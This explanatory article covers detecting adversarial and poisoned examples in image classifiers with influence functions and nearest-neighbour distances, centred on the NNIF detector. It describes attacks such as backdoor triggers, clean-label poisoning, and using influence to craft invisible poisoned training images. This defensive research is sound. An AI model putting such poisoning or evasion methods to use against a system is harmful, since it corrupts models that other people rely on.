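# Influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances for detecting adversarial and poisoned examples

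## What are adversarial and poisoned examples, and what can a detector measure?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks. An algorithm trains the network by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels people have given to thousands of example pictures. An attacker can alter a picture that the trained network has to classify, or tamper with the training pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the first evasion and the second poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances both link a prediction to particular training examples, and researchers have used them to look for both kinds of attack.

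### Altered test inputs

An adversarial example is a test input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the training process. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driverless car that fails to stop because its network misclassifies a slightly altered stop sign. People often cannot see the alteration. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) made three versions of one ostrich photograph that a leading network of the time classified as "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum".

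*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such small changes suffice because deep networks behave in a largely linear way. Many researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Much of what a network does is add up weighted input values. Suppose a picture has *n* values, the weights have average size *m*, and an attacker shifts every value by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by *ε* × *m* × *n*. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 0.007, far too little to notice, raises the sum by more than 21 times the average size of a weight. The effect is stronger in larger pictures.

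Networks can misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network trained on small photographs, it misclassified 87% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong classes an average probability of 96.6%. A detector therefore cannot rely on a drop in the network's confidence and needs other evidence.

### Altered training data

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model on all inputs, and NIST notes that these usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Attacks that change only a few predictions are harder to notice because the model still works normally on other inputs. The target is the test input whose prediction the attacker wants to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized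 Influence Estimation*, give the example of a retailer who tries to make a spam filter reject all of a competitor's emails.

The crudest poisoning method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels. To make a network misclassify a particular photograph of a cat, an attacker could insert several similar cat photographs labelled "dog", but anyone who looked through the data would see the wrong labels.

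In clean-label poisoning, every altered training example still carries a label a person would accept, either because the attacker wants to escape notice or because someone else assigns the labels. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some dog photographs so that the network represents them much as it represents the fish. A person would still label these photographs "dog", but a network that learns to classify them as dogs will tend to classify the fish as a dog too.

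A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first such attack, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later work on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An attacker can also build a backdoor without changing any labels, though this typically takes more poisoned examples.

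Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish backdoors from other poisoning by whether the attacker alters the test input as well as the training data. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger to the test input, but the fish photograph in the clean-label case is unaltered. Inspecting that photograph on its own would therefore reveal nothing, and any evidence of the attack lies in how the network connects it to the training data.

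### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

Each layer of a neural network computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer computes one score per class. The embedding of an input is the list of numbers, or vector, that the layer before the output computes for it, unless a writer names another layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes the layers as increasingly abstract representations of the input. By the end, simple weighted sums are enough to separate the classes.

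Because an embedding is a vector, it has a position, and one can measure distances between positions. A k-nearest-neighbour search uses this directly:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its embedding.
2. Run the new input through the same network and compute its embedding.
3. Measure the distance from the new embedding to each stored one, usually the ordinary straight-line distance.
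4. Sort the training examples by distance and keep the first *k*.

Each training example in the sorted list has a distance from the new input and a rank, which is 1 for the closest example, 2 for the next and so on. The search becomes a classifier if it predicts the most common label among the *k* nearest neighbours.

A network's predictions often match those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) classified each test image by a vote of its 30 nearest training examples and counted how often the result matched the network's prediction. They tested three networks of different depth on three image datasets. For the deepest network, agreement approached 100% by the end of training.

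The last layer only takes weighted sums of the embedding, so two inputs with almost the same embedding get almost the same class scores. Training also pushes the embeddings of examples in the same class towards the same side of the boundaries between classes. As a result, when an input's embedding is surrounded by those of dog images, the network will usually predict "dog".

The agreement between the network and the neighbour vote depends on the network having learnt something general. When Cohen and colleagues trained a network on randomly assigned labels, it eventually memorised the training set, and from then on its outputs on new images diverged from the neighbour vote. Forced overfitting on correctly labelled data also made the level of agreement differ between training and test images. A detector based on neighbours therefore assumes that the model it protects has learnt something general.

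Papernot and McDaniel turned the agreement into a check on individual predictions. They count the neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted class. The more there are, the less the training data supports the prediction. In their example, an attacker has altered a picture of a panda. Its neighbours in the early layers are still pandas, but school buses start to appear among them in later layers, and this change is the warning sign.

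Nearest neighbours can be less revealing when they are measured only in the last embedding. The network computes its prediction directly from that embedding, so an input it misclassifies as a school bus must already lie on the school-bus side of the boundary. Its nearest neighbours may well be school buses, which is consistent with the wrong prediction. This is a reason to use a second measurement that does not depend only on position.

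### Comparing influence with distance

A detector can use an influence function to estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on a test input would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The training example is helpful for that input if the extra weight would lower the loss, and harmful if it would raise it.

The training examples that most influence the prediction on a normal input should also be near neighbours of that input in the embedding. If they are not, that is evidence that someone has tampered with the input.

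Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) proposed this comparison in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* and used it to build a detector, Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions (NNIF). They illustrate the comparison with one photograph and its adversarial version, marking the 25 nearest neighbours and the 25 most helpful training examples for each on a two-dimensional map of the embedding. The two groups were close together around the normal photograph but far apart for the adversarial version. This single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

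Poisoned examples, unlike adversarial ones, are in the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker can often add only a few, perhaps 1% of the data, so those few must strongly influence the model's prediction on the target to change it. If an unusual number of training examples have a very large influence on one prediction, that prediction may be the attacker's target and those examples may be the poison.

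### The attacks and datasets in the main experiments

Attacks on test images differ mainly in the kind of change they keep small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out three common measures. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly. A fourth measure, L1, adds up the sizes of all the changes. The main NNIF experiments used six attacks, which between them cover all four:

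- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts all the pixels at once by the same small amount (L∞).
- JSMA, the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot; on handwritten digits it altered about 4% of the input on average (L0).
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest change that carries a picture over the nearest boundary between classes (L2).
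- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small overall change that lifts a wrong class above all the others (L2).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), makes many small changes in succession and keeps the total for each pixel within a fixed limit (L∞).
- EAD, the elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues, extends the Carlini-Wagner attack with a penalty that favours leaving most pixels alone (L1).

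These attacks are old for this field, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

The same experiments used three collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of everyday things, and SVHN has house-number digits cropped from street photographs. CIFAR-100 was the hardest for the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained for their detector, which classified 68% of its unaltered test images correctly, compared with 92% for CIFAR-10 and 95% for SVHN.

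### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and its user picks a threshold above which an input counts as suspicious. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that score above it. Because attacks are usually rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those at a false positive rate of 1%, about nine of every hundred alarms will be real.

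Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input above a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector can have a high AUC and still miss attacks at the low false positive rates that matter in use. For example, a detector that scores 10% of normal inputs above every adversarial input, and the other 90% below every adversarial input, has an AUC of 90% but catches no attacks at any false positive rate under 10%.

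Any such figure also depends on what the attacker knows, and the terms for this can be confusing. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and any defences. A black-box attacker has almost no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the model's parameters but not its training data.

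Cohen and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Their black-box attacker has the model's parameters but doesn't know that a detector exists. Their white-box attacker also knows the detection method and the training data, but not the detector's parameters. Their black-box attacker is therefore stronger than most readers would expect from the name, because having the model's parameters makes it much easier to compute an effective alteration. However, this attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, which makes it weak in the respect that matters most for testing one. NIST warns that researchers in this field have often tested defences against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks have later broken those defences.

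## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one training example?

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every image in a training set of 55,000 takes 55,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the existing model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Cook and Weisberg's 1980 experiments, for example, had 24 data points and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

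### Deriving the formula

Let *θ* be the model's parameters, *L*(*z*, *θ*) the loss on an example *z*, and *R*(*θ*) the average loss over all *n* training examples. The goal of training is to find the parameters *θ*\* that minimize *R*. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter.

1. Give one training example *z* a small extra weight *ε*. Training now minimises *R*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*, *θ*), so the best parameters depend on *ε*. Call them *θ*(*ε*), with *θ*(0) = *θ*\*.
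2. At a minimum every slope is zero, so ∇*R*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to *ε*, then set *ε* to 0. The result is *H* d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*) = 0. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction.
4. Solve for the rate at which the parameters move: d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).
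5. Apply the chain rule. The test loss changes at a rate equal to the test gradient times the rate at which the parameters move.

This gives the influence of the training example *z* on the test input:

influence = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which the parameters would move to fit *z* better. The inverse Hessian turns that direction into a parameter change. The change is large where the average loss is nearly flat, because the parameters can shift there without raising the loss on the other training examples much, and small where the loss curves sharply. The test gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss.

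Deleting an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/*n*, so the estimated change in test loss after a deletion is the influence multiplied by −1/*n*.

A simple example shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared difference. The best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. For the data point 10, the formula gives d*θ*/d*ε* = 6, so deleting it should change the fit by −6/5, or −1.2. The true mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is too small in magnitude because deleting one point in five is not a small change. With *n* points, the estimate divides by *n* where the exact answer divides by *n* − 1, so the gap nearly disappears for thousands of points.

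### Which sign means helpful

Influence here is a change in loss, so it is negative for helpful training examples and positive for harmful ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same convention as Koh and Liang.

Many papers reverse the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign because it estimates the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, a related method that scores each training example by how much it reduced the loss during training, so positive scores mark helpful examples. Koh and Liang also plot the negative of their quantity in some figures. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the sign convention each one uses.

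### Assumptions and tests against retraining

The derivation assumes that the average loss is smooth and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. It also assumes that training has reached that point, since otherwise the slopes in step 2 would not be zero. Finally, the change in the example's weight must be small, because the formula extrapolates along a straight line.

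Neural networks usually violate the first two. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that their loss surfaces often have directions that are flat or curve downwards, and that developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum. If any direction is flat, the Hessian has no inverse. If some directions curve downwards but none are flat, the inverse exists, but the formula no longer describes a move to a new minimum.

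Koh and Liang therefore compared the estimates with the results of retraining. Their first test met the assumptions. They trained a logistic regression model, which has a convex loss, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

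The second test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the same images. After 500,000 steps, the network had not reached a minimum. Its Hessian had directions of downward curvature, which Koh and Liang corrected for. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The network was tiny even for its time, and the test covered only the images with the largest estimates. Koh and Liang also started each retraining run from the trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps. Starting there keeps the new model close to the old one, which suits a method that assumes small changes. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which estimates for deep networks diverged from the results of retraining.

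In a third test, Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they kept the same trained model but computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining rose to 0.95. Many neural networks contain similar corners, so this result suggests that using a smoothed version can sometimes correct the estimate.

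### Computing the estimate without the Hessian

A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with *p* × *p* entries, which is 100 trillion entries for ten million parameters. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of *p*. Two observations make the calculation possible.

The order of multiplication affects how much computation is needed. Koh and Liang first compute *H*⁻¹∇*L*(test) for the test input, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Each test input therefore needs only one slow calculation, however many training examples there are, but a detector still has to repeat that calculation for every input it checks.

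The second is that the Hessian can be multiplied by a vector without computing the Hessian itself. The product *Hv* is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*, and standard software can calculate it with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The remaining problem is how to use products with *H* to compute a product with *H*⁻¹.

One method, conjugate gradients, computes *H*⁻¹*v* by searching for the vector *t* that minimises ½*t*ᵀ*Ht* − *v*ᵀ*t*. The search uses only products of the form *Ht*. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that each step goes through the whole training set.

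Koh and Liang found a stochastic method, LiSSA, to be faster. It starts from *r* = *v* and repeatedly replaces *r* with *v* + (*I* − *H*)*r*, where *I* is the identity matrix. If *r* stops changing, *Hr* equals *v*, so *r* is the required vector. Each step can estimate *H* from one randomly chosen training example or a small batch. In the logistic regression test, ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate results using 50,000 sampled examples, fewer than the training set contains. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

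LiSSA converges only if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, and it converges slowly in flat directions. If the curvature is a single number *h*, LiSSA adds up the series 1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + …, whose sum is 1/*h*. When *h* is 0.5, ten terms give almost exactly 2. When *h* is 0.01, the full sum is 100, but the first 100 terms add up to only 63. Large networks have many flat directions, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps.

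Damping handles directions in which the curvature is zero or negative by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, *λI*, to the Hessian. This raises the curvature in every direction by *λ* and makes the matrix invertible if *λ* is large enough. It also changes the estimate, because it shrinks the inverse most in the directions in which the parameters move most easily. With *λ* = 0.01, which Koh and Liang used for their convolutional network, the inverse falls only from 1 to 0.99 in a direction with curvature 1, but from 1,000 to 91 in a direction with curvature 0.001.

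Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect to damping. In the example above, adding damping of about 0.006 would also give 63 instead of 100. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested how much this matters by separating the estimate into parts from directions of high and low curvature, and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good influence estimates. Two researchers who use LiSSA with different numbers of steps may therefore get different rankings from the same model.

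### Scaling to large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to image models with 300 million. They replaced the repeated steps of LiSSA with an approximate Hessian that is cheap to invert, and they built it up in stages:

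1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the network itself as linear near its current parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
3. Within a layer, treat the incoming activations as statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. The layer's matrix then splits into two much smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, combined by an operation called the Kronecker product.
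4. Keep the directions that this approximation identifies, but measure the curvature along each of them again.

The first three stages make up a method called K-FAC, and the fourth turns it into EK-FAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million entries in total. Once the small matrices are ready, each new test input needs only some matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA has to start again for each one.

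Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA on small networks for tabular data and images, and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate and, over several test inputs, orders of magnitude faster. They measured accuracy against how the parameters would change if one example gained weight while a penalty kept the network close to its trained state. They did not use full retraining as the standard, because it would have taken too much compute for the language model. The comparison shows that EK-FAC is a good substitute for LiSSA, but it is weaker evidence about whether either method predicts the result of retraining from scratch.

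Even when the inverse takes little computation, influence functions still require a gradient for every training example. For a language model's whole training corpus, this would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues left out parts of each model, including the attention layers, and searched only a fraction of the corpus. They also processed dozens of test inputs together so that they could use each training gradient for all of them.

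Hong and colleagues tested whether approximating the Hessian makes influence scores less accurate. They trained small networks on 1,797 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to measure the actual effect of leaving out groups of examples. The closer the approximation was to the real Hessian, the better the influence scores predicted those effects. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton version did best, followed by the layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Under every method, the predictions were worse for deeper networks.

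Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that its error should be much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, because that error depends only on how accurately EK-FAC measures the curvatures. But their proof assumes that EK-FAC has found the right directions, and Hong and colleagues found that its directions matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. Wang and colleagues also point out that extra computation keeps reducing LiSSA's error but can't reduce EK-FAC's.

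Wang and colleagues combined the two methods, using the EK-FAC matrix to speed up LiSSA-style iteration so that it needed only hundreds of steps. On a convolutional network, the kind most used for images in the adversarial-example literature, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.25 for EK-FAC, and 0.6 for the combined method when averaged over several trained copies of the network. The choice of approximation can evidently make a large difference to an influence-based detector, even if the idea behind the detector is sound.

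*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) continues the work on scale by storing compressed training gradients so that later test inputs can reuse them. Li, Le and colleagues have applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million training examples. Researchers also still use EK-FAC with damping, for instance in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar.

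### Why influence and proximity overlap

The most influential training examples are often near neighbours of the test input, even though the formula contains no distance term. We can see why in a classifier's last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and converts the scores into probabilities. The prediction error for each class is its predicted probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each last-layer weight is the error for its class times the embedding entry it multiplies.

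Now consider only these weights and replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. Influence becomes minus the dot product of two gradients, and that dot product splits into two factors:

influence ≈ −(test error · training error) × (test embedding · training embedding)

The first factor measures how far the two prediction errors agree, and the second measures how similar the embeddings are. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same product to measure, with little computation, how training on one word affects another. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) show that the full influence function and TracIn also split into error terms and a similarity term, but with a more complicated similarity term.

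The embedding factor is closely related to distance. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. If all embeddings had the same length, the nearest training example would also be the one with the largest dot product. In practice lengths vary, so a long embedding can have a large dot product with a test embedding even when the two are not close.

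The error factor largely determines the sign. If two examples have the same label, both errors are negative for that class and positive for the rest, so the factor is positive. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) uses this to explain why gradients from the same class almost always agree. If the labels differ, the factor is usually negative but less stable, and a little noise in the scores can flip its sign.

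The error factor also explains why a near neighbour can have almost no influence. If the network gives a neighbour's correct label a probability of 0.9999, the neighbour's error is about 0.0001. Another training example of the same class, predicted with probability 0.9, has an error of about 0.1, which is a thousand times larger. Even if this second example is only a hundredth as similar to the test input, it has roughly ten times the neighbour's influence. When a network fits most of its training data very closely, most examples have little estimated influence, however close they are to the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd renormalise their estimates to correct for this.

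### An example with three points

As an example, suppose a two-class logistic model has weights (2, 0) and uses each input as its own embedding. The model's score for a point is twice the point's first coordinate, and the predicted probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where e ≈ 2.718. All the points have label 1, so the size of the error is 1 minus the predicted probability. For the test point (1, 0), this is 0.119.

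| Training point | Distance from test point | Predicted probability | Size of error | Dot product with test point | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.1 | −0.013 |
| B (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.5 | −0.016 |

For A, the influence is −(0.119 × 0.100 × 1.1), and for B it is −(0.119 × 0.269 × 0.5). Both points are helpful, but B is more helpful, although it is eleven times farther from the test point and a nearest-neighbour search would rank A first. A is more than twice as similar to the test point, but the model already fits A well, and B's larger error outweighs the difference in similarity.

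If A had the wrong label, its error would be 0.900 with the opposite sign, and its influence would be +0.118. A would then be harmful, and its influence would be about nine times as large in magnitude as before. Its distance from the test point would stay the same, so distance alone can't show this change.

Restoring the Hessian can change the ranking again. Suppose the two coordinates tend to rise together in the training data, and the inverse Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and −0.6 off it. A's influence stays at −0.013, but B's becomes +0.003. Upweighting B now raises the model's second weight, and the first weight falls slightly to compensate on the other training examples. The test point's loss depends only on the first weight, so it goes up. B is now harmful even though it has the same label as the test point and a positive dot product with it.

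The same thing happens in real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of the training images on a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, but when they included it, many of the 7s were harmful. When they left out the training error instead, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. Grosse and colleagues also found the plain gradient dot product less accurate than EK-FAC or LiSSA in every task they tried. The two-factor formula therefore explains the overlap with distance well, but it is a poor replacement for the full estimate.

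How closely influence follows distance also depends on the model. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on photographs of dogs and fish. The first was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. Training images farther from the test image in pixel distance had less influence on it, and nearby fish mostly helped it classify a test fish while nearby dogs mostly hurt. The second was Inception, a large pre-trained network in which they retrained only the top layer. Influence followed pixel distance much less closely in this network, and some of the most helpful training images for the test fish were dogs. Distances between embeddings would probably have followed influence better than pixel distances, but Koh and Liang did not report them.

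Influence estimates that use only the last layer can rank training examples poorly. Yeh and colleagues found that, in text classifiers, examples share so many last-layer features that their influences are large but partly cancel out. Removing the training texts with the highest last-layer influence often changed the prediction very little. Removing those ranked highest by the first layer, which represents individual words, had four to ten times as much effect. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers of their language models. These results come from text models and may not carry over to image classifiers, but they give a reason to expect that an estimate over all layers contains information that last-layer embeddings lack.

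An attacker can also use the formula for clean-label poisoning. Koh and Liang adapted it to calculate how to change a training image to raise the loss on a chosen test image. With the Inception classifier, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of 591 test images (57%). Changing ten training images was enough for all but one. Altering ambiguous or mislabelled images was most effective because their errors are large. The changes moved images in directions in which the training data varies little, where the inverse Hessian is large. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in the embedding, so Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might be able to detect them there.

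## How does the combined detector work, and what does it cost?

Cohen and colleagues presented NNIF in 2020 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The detector works alongside a trained classifier without changing it. A small second model uses the comparison between influence and distance to estimate whether the input is adversarial.

### The algorithm

Cohen and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used 49,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and discarded every validation and test image that the network misclassified before any attack. They then fitted a separate detector for each attack:

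1. Attack each remaining validation image, which gives a normal and an attacked version.
2. For each version, compute the influence of all 49,000 training images on its loss.
3. Sort the training images by influence and keep the *M* most helpful and the *M* most harmful.
4. Sort the training images again, this time by distance from the version's embedding. Look up the rank and the Euclidean (straight-line) distance of each image kept in step 3.
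5. Arrange the results in four groups of *M* numbers: helpful ranks, helpful distances, harmful ranks and harmful distances.
6. Train a logistic regression on these 4*M* numbers to tell attacked versions from normal ones.

To check a new input, the detector repeats steps 2 to 5 and passes the resulting numbers to the logistic regression, which outputs a probability of attack. Steps 4 and 5 can also use other layers of the network, and each extra layer adds 4*M* numbers.

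Cohen and colleagues chose *M* by cross-validation, trying values from 10 to 500. The best value ranged from 50 for FGSM to 500 for EAD on CIFAR-10, and was never above 50 on CIFAR-100. With *M* at 500, the logistic regression has 2,000 inputs per layer but fewer than 1,900 validation images to train on, so it could easily overfit, though cross-validation reduces this risk.

The evaluation excluded misclassified images, so its scores do not measure how often NNIF raises false alarms on normal images that the network misclassifies. Such mistakes would be common in use, since the CIFAR-100 network gets about a third of normal test images wrong.

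The published description of NNIF has a sign error that would affect anyone implementing the method from it. Cohen and colleagues define influence as a change in loss, so the most helpful examples have the lowest scores, but their pseudocode picks the highest scores as helpful. Their software avoids the error because it calls the Darkon library, which leaves the minus sign out of the influence formula, so high scores do mean helpful (Neosapience, *Source code for darkon.influence.influence*, 2017).

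### An example with five training points

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats and uses each input's two coordinates as its embedding. Its score for "dog" is twice the first coordinate, so it predicts "dog" when that coordinate is positive and "cat" when it is negative. The training set contains three dogs (A, B and C) and two cats (D and E).

A normal dog photograph has the embedding (1.0, 1.1). An attack moves it to (−0.2, 1.1), just across the boundary, so the classifier now predicts "cat". The identity matrix again replaces the Hessian, so influence is minus the product of the two prediction errors and the dot product of the two embeddings.

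| Training point | Distance from normal input (rank) | Influence on normal input | Distance from attacked input (rank) | Influence on attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dog (1.0, 1.0) | 0.10 (1) | −0.030 | 1.20 (2) | +0.043 |
| B, dog (0.8, 1.2) | 0.22 (2) | −0.042 | 1.00 (1) | +0.078 |
| C, dog (2.0, 0.2) | 1.35 (3) | −0.005 | 2.38 (5) | −0.001 |
| D, cat (−1.0, 2.2) | 2.28 (4) | +0.020 | 1.36 (3) | −0.125 |
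| E, cat (−1.5, 2.0) | 2.66 (5) | +0.004 | 1.58 (4) | −0.048 |

The classifier gives the attacked input a 0.401 probability of being a dog and gives D a probability of 0.119. If both are cats, these probabilities are also the errors. The dot product is 2.62, so the influence is −(0.401 × 0.119 × 2.62), or −0.125.

With *M* = 2, NNIF keeps the two lowest and the two highest influences for each input and looks up their ranks and distances:

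| Input | Helpful ranks | Helpful distances | Harmful ranks | Harmful distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, predicted "dog" | 2, 1 | 0.22, 0.10 | 4, 5 | 2.28, 2.66 |
| Attacked, predicted "cat" | 3, 4 | 1.36, 1.58 | 1, 2 | 1.00, 1.20 |

The two most helpful examples for the normal input are its two nearest neighbours. The attacked input's nearest neighbours are still dogs, which now count against the prediction, and the helpful cats are farther away. All four groups of numbers change, so a logistic regression could easily separate the two inputs.

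If the attack had moved the photograph farther, to (−1.4, 2.0), among the cats, the two most helpful examples would have been D and E, at ranks 2 and 1. A normal cat photograph at that position would have exactly the same features, so NNIF could not distinguish the attacked photograph from the normal one.

This limit applies whenever influence depends only on the last layer, because two inputs with the same embedding then have the same prediction, influences and distances. Influence can add information beyond the embedding only through the gradients of earlier layers, which can differ between two such inputs. Darkon uses every trainable layer by default, and NNIF's software keeps that setting.

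### Which label does an attacked input get?

The influence formula needs a label for the test input, because the loss measures error against a label. When the detector is deployed, nobody knows the true label of a new input. If Cohen and colleagues had used true labels in their experiments, they would have made the test easier than real use.

The experiments keep only the normal images that the model classifies correctly, so the true label always matches the prediction for a normal image and never does for a successfully attacked one. Suppose an attack places a dog photograph deep among the cats. If influence were computed with the true label, "dog", the most helpful training examples would mostly be dogs, which would be far from the photograph. That distance would come from the label and would be weak evidence of an attack.

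The paper's pseudocode passes a label along with each attacked image but does not define it, although the text refers to the training examples associated with the image's "prediction". In a public copy of the NNIF code, the script *calc hvp* sets this label to the class that the network predicts. It does this separately for the normal and attacked versions of each image, so an attacked image of a dog that the network classifies as a cat gets the label "cat". NNIF therefore doesn't need the image's true class, which a user wouldn't have.

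The copy differs from the paper in some details. For example, it scores 5,000 training images for each test image, while the paper reports 10,000. It is still good evidence on the label, because the paper's wording supports the same conclusion.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also replaces the true label with the model's own prediction, in a different influence-based detector for inputs on which a model behaves abnormally.

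### How much does influence add to distance?

Cohen and colleagues tested which of the four groups of features matter by fitting detectors with some of them left out. They used CIFAR-10, four attacks and only the last embedding. The AUC scores, in per cent, were:

| Features used | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful distances | 84.19 | 97.41 | 99.79 | 97.27 |
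| Helpful ranks | 64.85 | 85.27 | 98.27 | 81.91 |
| Harmful distances | 78.99 | 83.23 | 82.11 | 89.97 |
| Harmful ranks | 51.40 | 51.93 | 66.14 | 53.14 |
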